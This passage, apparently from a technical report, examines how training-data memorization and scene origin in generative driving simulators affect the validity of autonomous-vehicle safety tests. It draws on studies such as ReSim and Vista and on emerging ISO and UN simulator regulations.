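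Extraction suits the engineer's problem because the engineer already has the simulator's output. If the generated collision matched the web clip down to the dent in the van's door and a pedestrian with a yellow umbrella, and the inputs mentioned neither, the match would be better evidence of memorization than a positive membership test. If the engineer had set the van's path, a matching path would not be evidence of memorization, because the inputs would explain it.

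*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models (2025)* also states that a low average false positive rate guarantees nothing about an individual record. It proposes controlling the expected share of wrong entries in a list of flagged records instead. With a limit of 5%, a list of 20 clips should contain, on average, no more than about one wrong clip. This guarantee is more useful to someone screening many candidates, but the list may be empty, as it was in an experiment on an open language model.

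### Planting clips to measure a test's error

Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests when the tester controls the training data. A simulator's developer does, and can plant rare clips before training to measure how often a test is wrong:

1. Collect pairs of rare clips that are alike in content, length, source and difficulty for the model.
2. Flip a coin for each pair. Put one clip in the training data and keep the other out.
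3. Train the simulator as usual.
4. Run the test on all the clips, and count the planted clips it catches and the held-out clips it wrongly flags.

The coin flips ensure that the two groups differ systematically only in membership. López Amado and colleagues did something similar by planting images in one of two small generators.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of a full-size training run for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs. The institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without those documents, so the researchers could compare models trained with and without them. Zhang and colleagues consider this comparison out of reach for commercial models.

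Even with this comparison, their main test detected only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once, at a 1% false positive rate. Tests without a comparison model detected at most 1.6%. If only 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99 in 100 flagged documents would be non-members. When Banaei and colleagues allowed at most 5% of flagged documents to be non-members, the main test identified no members, even in a pool where half the documents were members. A refined version identified 54 of 4,832.

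The test worked better on papers that the model had seen more often, catching 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A simulator's developer should therefore plant clips only as often as real rare clips appear in the training data, because planting them more often would make the test look better than it is. Documents planted early in the run had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end, so the developer should also spread planted clips throughout training.

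The new model also assigned higher probability to papers it had not trained on, because it had trained on similar ones. For scientific papers, this increase was nearly twice as large as the extra increase from training on the paper itself. A simulator that trains on many collisions may similarly get better at all collisions, so the held-out clips have to show collisions too.

Planting enough clips is difficult when the clips are rare. Suppose a developer plants 300 clips and holds out another 300, and the test wrongly flags 3 of the held-out clips. The measured false positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. At a 10% prior and a true positive rate of 12.6%, a positive result would be right between 33% and 88% of the time. Holding out 300 rare clips also means training the simulator without them, and a company with only 60 flood clips may not want to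 give up any.

The developer can use the same planted clips to check the other steps. For example, they could prompt the simulator with the clips' captions, pick out the copies by eye, and count how many of the copies the search traces to the right clip.

A company that buys its base model can plant clips only in its own driving footage. The results would not give the error rate for the web clip, because the base model would have been trained on that clip at a different stage and alongside different data.

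The engineer may learn more by testing whether the model trained on a whole collection. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a set of documents 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This also depended on having a close comparison model, and they would have needed 87 pairs with only the public version from before the last stage of training. If the engineer could show that the base model trained on most of the channel that posted the van clip, the prior for that clip might rise from 10% to 80%. A positive test on the clip would then be right 98% of the time, and even after a negative test, the clip would probably be in the training data.

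### Recording origin when building the scene

Engineers can avoid much of this detective work by building rare scenes from known recordings and keeping track of what they change.

*World Engine* (2026) describes a system that does this to train driving software, which its developers tested on the public nuPlan dataset and on Huawei's production system. The system runs the driving software on recorded drives and looks for moments when the software's planned path would make the car hit something or leave the road. It found 5,340 such moments in about half of nuPlan's standard training scenes. It then rebuilds each scene in three dimensions from the camera and lidar recordings, with every vehicle as a separate object. A diffusion model generates new paths for the other road users, such as a sudden lane change in front of the car. One recorded event can produce hundreds of variants.

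Each variant therefore has a known starting point, and the engineer can look up which drive the street came from, what each vehicle looked like and how it really moved. But the failure may never have happened. The system finds failures by replaying the recorded traffic, which doesn't react when the software takes a different path from the human driver. A recorded van that would have braked in reality keeps going and hits the car.

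The new paths are the least certain part. A generative model produces them, so the movement that causes the collision could be copied from the training data or be something no driver would do. Starting from a real drive doesn't guarantee that the changes are realistic, though *World Engine* argues that it keeps its scenarios physically plausible. The paper acknowledges that the model doesn't capture all real interactions accurately, particularly those with pedestrians and cyclists, and that the images get worse when the car moves far from its recorded route. The system also can't produce a kind of danger that the fleet has never met, because it can only start from recorded events.

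Waymo converts dashcam and phone videos, which may come from outside its fleet, into simulations. The company says this gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality" because the simulations come from real footage. If the engineer converted the web clip of the van, they would know where the collision came from without testing the base model for it.

However, an ordinary dashcam records only one view and no lidar, so the simulator has to generate the lidar and everything beside and behind the car. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so the generated lidar could put the van a few meters too near or too far, even if the image is a perfect copy. Waymo has published examples from Norway, Arches National Park and Death Valley, but no measurements of how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar. It could test this on its own drives by converting only the camera video and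 comparing the result with the lidar the car recorded.

The link to the recording also weakens once the simulated car does something the original driver didn't. If the driver in the web clip braked and the software doesn't, the simulator has to generate what the van does next. A useful record of origin would therefore include when the simulation diverges from the footage, as well as the source of each object and each sensor's data.

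The engineer could start with a recorded drive through the church crossroads and add a van that follows a path recorded somewhere else. The engineer would then know that the scene was recombined, without having to search for its source. But the van's driver was responding to a different junction and different traffic, and might have seen the car and stopped at this one.

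## What does a case's origin say about the validity of a safety test?

A scene's origin affects how much weight a test result deserves, but it can't show that the driving software would do the same on a real road. How much the origin matters also depends on the purpose of the test. Testers use simulated scenes to find hazards, to estimate how often the software fails, and to support a claim that a car is safe. A scene that is good enough for finding hazards may be useless for the other two purposes.

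In the example of the flooded residential street, the driving software slows down but continues into water deep enough to stall the car. This gives an engineer looking for hazards a lead to follow up. An analyst estimating a failure rate also needs to know how often cars meet floods like this one. Whoever writes the safety case, the documented argument that the car is safe enough to deploy, has to show that the simulator simulates floods accurately in general.

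### Finding hazards

When testers search for hazards, a false alarm mostly wastes engineering time, so they can use scenes of any origin as long as they check the failures afterward.

Memorized floods are the easiest to follow up because the engineer can watch the original clip, see how deep the water was and find out what happened to the cars. However, a simulator that only replays recordings can't reveal a hazard that nobody has filmed.

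Recombined scenes put known dangers in new places, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 kinds of hazard and 200 streets, there are 6,000 ways to put one hazard on a street and 87,000 ways to put two different hazards on the same street. But the parts may not fit together. Water should collect at the bottom of a sloping street, for example, but water that the simulator copied from a level street may not collect there.

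An invented scene can expose either a real weakness in the driving software or a fault in the simulator. The simulator might generate floodwater so still that it mirrors the sky perfectly, which no training clip shows, and the software might mistake the reflection for open road. Real water can be that still, so the weakness may be real. But if the water flickers in and out between frames and the software speeds up whenever it disappears, the fault lies with the simulator. To tell which it is, the engineer can rerun the scene with different starting noise, build the same flood in a conventional simulator that calculates the physics, or drive a real car toward shallow water on a test track. If the software keeps failing, its developers should fix it, whether the scene was memorized or invented.

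An engineer runs these checks after the software fails a test. If the simulator makes a dangerous situation look harmless, the software passes and the engineer has no reason to run them.

### When a simulator makes dangerous driving look safe

Most driving footage shows competent driving. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulators trained only on such footage produce falsely safe outcomes. They have few examples of what follows a dangerous action, so when the driving software chooses one, they may keep the car on the road despite the steering command, or change the scene so that the car no longer hits anything.

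Yang and colleagues built their own simulator, ReSim, from an open video model called CogVideoX. They trained it on three collections of five-second clips:

- 4 million clips from OpenDV, a large collection of driving videos from the web
- 85,000 clips from NAVSIM, which records the car's actions along with the video
- 88,000 clips from CARLA, a conventional simulator that uses computer graphics

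The CARLA clips were the new addition, making up about 2% of the total. A competent program drove the car in some clips, while in others a program chose steering angles and speeds at random, which produced the kinds of dangerous driving that people avoid on real roads.

The researchers tested how closely ReSim followed a requested path by estimating the car's path from each generated video and comparing the two. They used 540 scenes from a Waymo dataset that ReSim had not trained on. Adding the CARLA clips reduced the average difference from 1.18 to 0.86. Real video scored 0.58 because the path estimates are imperfect, so the error above that level fell by more than half.

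Those 540 tests, however, used ordinary driving. For dangerous actions, people compared videos from different simulators and preferred ReSim both for realism and for following the requested path. Neither measurement compares a generated crash with a real one.

Another experiment tested whether ReSim could help choose the safer of two plans. It used 300 difficult NAVSIM situations in which one of two driving programs succeeded and the other failed. ReSim generated a video of each plan's predicted outcome. A second model, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other mistakes, scored the videos, and the researchers used the plan with the higher score.

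| Way of choosing | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always use the first program | 47.7 |
| Always use the second program | 47.2 |
| Vista, an older driving simulator | 59.2 |
| Average the two plans, no simulator | 66.8 |
| ReSim without the CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Choosing with Vista was worse than averaging the two plans without any simulator. The CARLA clips added 4.4 points to ReSim's score, which still left it 20 points short of a perfect choice. ReSim's much larger lead over Vista doesn't isolate the clips' contribution, because ReSim also has a different base model and training method. For example, Yang and colleagues trained it more often on very noisy video, since a model can restore slightly noisy frames by averaging neighboring frames without learning how things move.

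ReSim also shows that a memorized event need not be real. If ReSim copied a crash from a CARLA clip, a search would correctly find the source, but the crash itself was simulated and followed CARLA's physics. An engineer who finds a match therefore needs to know whether the record is real or simulated. Adding the simulated records still made ReSim follow instructions better on real streets.

### Better pictures, worse traffic

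A simulator's video can also look more realistic while its traffic becomes less realistic. *Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares Vista with Stable Video Diffusion, the general video model that Vista's developers fine-tuned on driving footage. The table shows results on nuScenes scenes that neither model was trained on. An object's duration is correct if the object stays in the generated video as long as it did in the real one.

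| Measure | Stable Video Diffusion | Vista |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real images (FID, lower is better) | 20.7 | 6.9 |
| Car stops correctly at a red light | 30% | 12% |
| Objects with the correct duration | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| Objects that disappear too early | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Objects that stay too long | 25.5% | 22.9% |

Vista's pictures were much closer to real ones, but its car stopped at red lights less than half as often as the other model's. When either model stopped the car, other cars had often already stopped in front of it, so the models may have been responding to the traffic rather than the light. The differences in how long objects stayed were small, and one favored Vista.

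Chang and colleagues suggest that driving footage is too repetitive. Vehicles, people and animals move an average of only about 11% of the picture's width over 2.5 seconds, so a model can improve its pictures a lot by getting the road and buildings right. When they fine-tuned the model on driving footage mixed with videos of other human activities, 12.1% of objects disappeared too early. That recovered part of the loss, but the pictures were less realistic than Vista's.

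The study also tested Vista on scenes from its own training data. Vista gave 60.8% of objects the correct duration in those scenes, compared with 62.8% in unseen scenes, so having trained on a scene did not help it predict how long objects should stay. A tester who finds a generated scene's source in the training data therefore can't assume that the generated traffic moves correctly.

The red-light result matters less for safety tests than it may seem, because Chang and colleagues had the models control the car, whereas in a safety test the driving software does. But the simulator still controls everyone else on the road. If it doesn't model traffic lights correctly, it may generate a truck that runs a red light for no reason, or cross traffic that stops when it should go. Both models are also old, and larger simulators may do better.

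### Familiar floods and repeated copies

Suppose an analyst runs the driving software through 100 generated floods and it fails in 20 of them. The analyst searches the simulator's training data and finds that 60 of the scenes copy clips the driving software also trained on. The software failed in only 4 of these 60 scenes but in 16 of the other 40. Its failure rate on unfamiliar floods is therefore 40%, twice the overall rate of 20%.

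If the software being tested was trained on the same events that the simulator memorized, it may have learned what to do in those exact cases, so passing them proves little. Failing one is more worrying than usual, because the software couldn't handle the event even after training on it.

A memorized scene can still make an excellent test if the company trains the simulator on the original clip but leaves that clip out of the driving software's training data. The test then uses a real event that is new to the software. The company has to plan this before training and leave out every clip of the event, or the software may learn it from another driver's video. Systems such as *World Engine*, which build scenes from known recordings, make the separation easier to check.

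The separation is harder when one model does several jobs, as Waymo's foundation model does in driving, simulation and grading. If that model has learned to treat deep, still water as wet road, the simulator might show a flooded road as harmless, the driving software might drive into the water, and the grader might pass the result. Nobody has reported such a case at Waymo, but a test can't rule it out when all three parts rely on the same model.

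Yang and colleagues also used ReSim to drive, by adding a small network that estimates the car's path from the generated video. They trained this network on NAVSIM recordings, which they had also used to train ReSim. They tested the result on a separate part of NAVSIM, where it scored 86.6. The test scenes were therefore different from the training scenes, but they may have shown some of the same streets, since NAVSIM's training and test locations overlap.

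Repeated copies cause another problem. If the 60 familiar scenes all copied one clip, their results would be close to a single result counted 60 times. Analysts can estimate how many independent scenes a collection is worth with

effective number = (total scenes)² / (sum of the squared number of scenes from each source)

With 60 scenes from one source and 40 from separate sources, the effective number of scenes is 100² / (60² + 40), or about 2.7. The 100 scenes are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones because a single clip has so much weight in the result. Counting each source once would raise the effective number to 41. The formula treats copies as identical, so its result is too low if the driving software acts differently in each run and makes the scenes develop differently.

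Copies also inflate coverage, the share of relevant situations that a set of tests includes. A company could report 100 flood tests when it has tested only 41 distinct floods. Inflated coverage also matters for regulation. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes a new UN regulation as the first global one to require coverage evidence before approval, though Foretellix sells testing tools and benefits from that reading.

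### Estimating a failure rate

If none of these problems applies and the software really fails in 20% of floods, the analyst still needs to know how often floods happen. The number of failures that floods add is

failures per million miles = floods per million miles × share of floods in which the software fails

If a car meets such a flood once in 10 million miles (0.1 per million miles) and fails in 20% of these floods, they add 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 failures per million miles, or one in 50 million miles. But the analyst may know the frequency of floods only to within a factor of 100.

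| One flood every | Failures per million miles | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 0.2 | 5 million |
| 10 million miles | 0.02 | 50 million |
| 100 million miles | 0.002 | 500 million |

Generating more floods would not narrow the estimate of failures per million miles much. With 20 failures in 100 independent scenes, the true share of failures could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. With 2,000 failures in 10,000 scenes, that range would shrink to about 19% to 21%, but the estimate of failures per million miles would still span a factor of 100.

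The failure rate also depends on the mix of floods. Suppose 80 of the 100 generated floods are shallow and the software fails in 4 of them, while 20 are deep and it fails in 16. The software would then fail in about 9% of real floods if 5% of them are deep, and in about 43% if half are deep. Generative models may get the mix wrong, since Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that they can produce rare features too seldom. An engineer's prompts also change the mix.

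An analyst can't tell from a scene's origin how often such scenes occur or in what mix. A memorized flood shows that at least one camera filmed such an event, but people post videos of floods because they are unusual, and nobody knows how many miles of uneventful driving went unposted. For a recombined scene, the analyst might know how often each part occurs, but multiplying those frequencies gives the frequency of the whole scene only if the parts are independent, and floods and stalled cars clearly are not.

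A company's own driving logs are more useful because the company knows how far its cars drove. If they met 2 floods in 20 million miles, the best estimate is 0.1 per million miles, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.012 to 0.36, a factor of 30. If the company searched 20 million miles of logs thoroughly and found no floods, the frequency would probably be below 0.15 per million miles. If the cars failed in 20% of floods, floods would then add at most 0.03 failures per million miles. A search for an invented scene's origin can therefore give at most an upper limit on how often the scene occurs.

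That limit applies only while the cars keep driving on similar roads in similar weather. Robotaxi companies can also change the limit themselves. When Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during the November 2026 storm, its cars encountered fewer floods, although their software was no better at handling them.

ISO 34505 (2025), a standard for evaluating automated driving test cases, lists a scenario's frequency separately from how critical and how complex it is.

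### What ISO and the UN ask of a simulator

A developer might claim in a safety case that the driving software always stops before water deep enough to stall the car. A memorized flood can support this claim by showing that such water occurs on real streets, and the tester can compare the simulation with the original clip. Recombined floods can extend the claim to more streets if the tester shows that the water behaves realistically on each one. An invented flood adds little until the tester has independent evidence that real water could behave that way.

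On October 7, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first international standard for judging whether a simulator is good enough for safety testing. It is a publicly available specification, which is a preliminary standard. It sets criteria for virtual test environments in both open-loop tests, where the driving software's actions don't affect its later inputs, and closed-loop tests, where they do.

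According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard assesses how well a simulator performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. According to ISO, a late draft was meant for developers, test organizations and regulators, and covered tests ranging from software-only ones to those with a real vehicle connected to the simulation.

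The standard does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, such as those of sensors or vehicle motion. This makes sense for a conventional simulator, which consists of many separate models. In a generative simulator, one network may produce the light, the water, the other cars and the camera image, so it isn't obvious where the test environment ends and an individual model begins. Wayve, which helped write the standard, told Highways News that it hopes the standard will expand to cover "the latest advances in simulation methods", which suggests that models like GAIA-3 are not yet fully covered.

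The UN has written two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where a government authority approves each type of vehicle, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also works for countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both went to a vote in June 2026. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on July 30, and it will count as adopted six months after that date unless more than a fifth of them object.

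As UN News (2026) reports, manufacturers will have to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance, which EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, reproduces, already has an annex on this subject. For the new rules, London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, lists what the draft asks of manufacturers:

- describe their simulation tools and what the tools are suitable for
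- document limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty
- estimate numerical errors
- explain any differences between simulated and real results

London works for the simulation company rFpro, which has an interest in stricter rules, but other sources support the main points. *ADS* (2026), from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists a June 2026 amendment that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, adds that regulators would judge whether a test environment is suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

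The draft UN regulation sets no minimum accuracy for simulators. In meeting records from GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring cars in service than on tests with strict pass marks. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' US trade group, complains that for simulation the draft covers even the qualifications of individual staff but gives no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation.

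ISO's published scope for its standard does not mention the origin of generated scenes, and neither do these accounts of the UN rules. A manufacturer could still have to discuss origin when it documents limitations. For example, if the simulator's driving footage contains no water deeper than 20 centimeters, a regulator would want to know that before accepting tests in half a meter of water.

Regulators may also be able to expose a replayed recording without tracing its source. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let an assessor ask for variations of a tested scenario, such as different starting conditions. If the assessor raises the water level and reverses the direction of approach, a working simulation should respond correctly, while a copied clip probably won't.

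### Comparing the simulator with the road

Wayve says that early results in GAIA-3 closely match those on real roads. Such a match is the right kind of evidence for a simulator, wherever its scenes come from. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how many versions of the driving software Wayve compared, what it counted as a match and how many of the situations were dangerous. Wayve's project with the University of Warwick on validating such simulators may provide some of this information.

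Close agreement overall can hide errors in rare cases. Suppose a company compares simulated and real results in 1,000 ordinary situations and 5 floods, and the results agree in 980 of the ordinary situations but only 2 of the floods. Overall agreement is nearly 98%, even though the simulator is wrong about most of the floods. Even if the results had agreed in all 5 floods, that is such a small sample that the simulator could still plausibly be wrong about as many as 45% of floods.

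Road evidence can help check a simulator against a real event. One of Waymo's 2026 recalls followed the April incident in which an unoccupied car kept driving after detecting flood water. Waymo could rebuild that road in its simulator and run the same software version 100 times with different starting noise. If the simulated car enters the water in 60 runs, the simulator is consistent with what happened. If it does so in only 3, either the real outcome was unlikely or the simulator is missing something, such as how the water looked to the car's sensors.

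The November storm in the Bay Area adds cases for comparison, probably with newer software, but a few floods can't establish a failure rate.

Waymo also issued a recall over construction zones in 2026. Construction zones allow a better comparison because cars meet them far more often. Suppose the software mishandles 8 of 400 real construction zones, or 2%, and 3% of simulated ones. The real rate could plausibly be from 1% to 4%, so the two results are compatible. The company should also check individual zones, because the rates could be similar for different reasons. For example, the software might fail when lane markings are missing on real roads and when cones are misplaced in the simulator.

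Both recalls concern how Waymo's cars behave on the road, so neither is evidence that its simulator caused the problem. The simulator may have simulated these situations well or badly, or Waymo may not have tested them in it.

If Waymo trained its simulator on the recording of the April flood and then tested the simulator against that flood, a match would prove very little, because the simulator could be reproducing the recording. Waymo should run the test before adding the recording to the training data. If the simulator is built on a closed base model, footage of an incident that made the news may already be in that model's general video data by the next version.

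### Do physical checks make origin unimportant?

Some testers might reasonably ignore a scene's origin and concentrate on whether it obeys physics and whether the simulator's results match real driving. This view has a lot of support. ReSim improved after training on crashes that never happened, and Vista was no more accurate on scenes it had trained on than on new ones. Even a copied scene can be unrealistic, for example if a sofa falls from a truck exactly as it did in the original clip even though the truck is now slower.

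Physical checks also work on any scene, without access to the training data. If a generated van stops from 15 meters per second in half a second without hitting anything, it has decelerated at 30 meters per second squared, about three times what good tires can achieve on a dry road. The tester can discard the scene without knowing whether the simulator copied the van, combined it from several clips or made it up.

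But many of the errors that matter on the road break no physical law. A car that drives smoothly through a red light and a pedestrian who steps backward into traffic both move realistically. The tester can't calculate whether people behave like that, or how often, and the rarest kinds of behavior may not have occurred often enough on real roads to compare with the simulator's results. In such cases, one real clip of a driver doing the same thing may be the best evidence that the scene is plausible, even if the simulator never trained on that clip.

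A tester with limited time should start by checking the simulation's physics and comparing it with real roads. A company that has its own training data should also search it, because a match can show that the driving software was trained on the scene or that the simulator was trained on the event used to validate it. Membership tests on a closed base model are a worse use of time. For a flood, the tester would probably learn more from a few hours of measuring how a real car's sensors respond to different depths of water.
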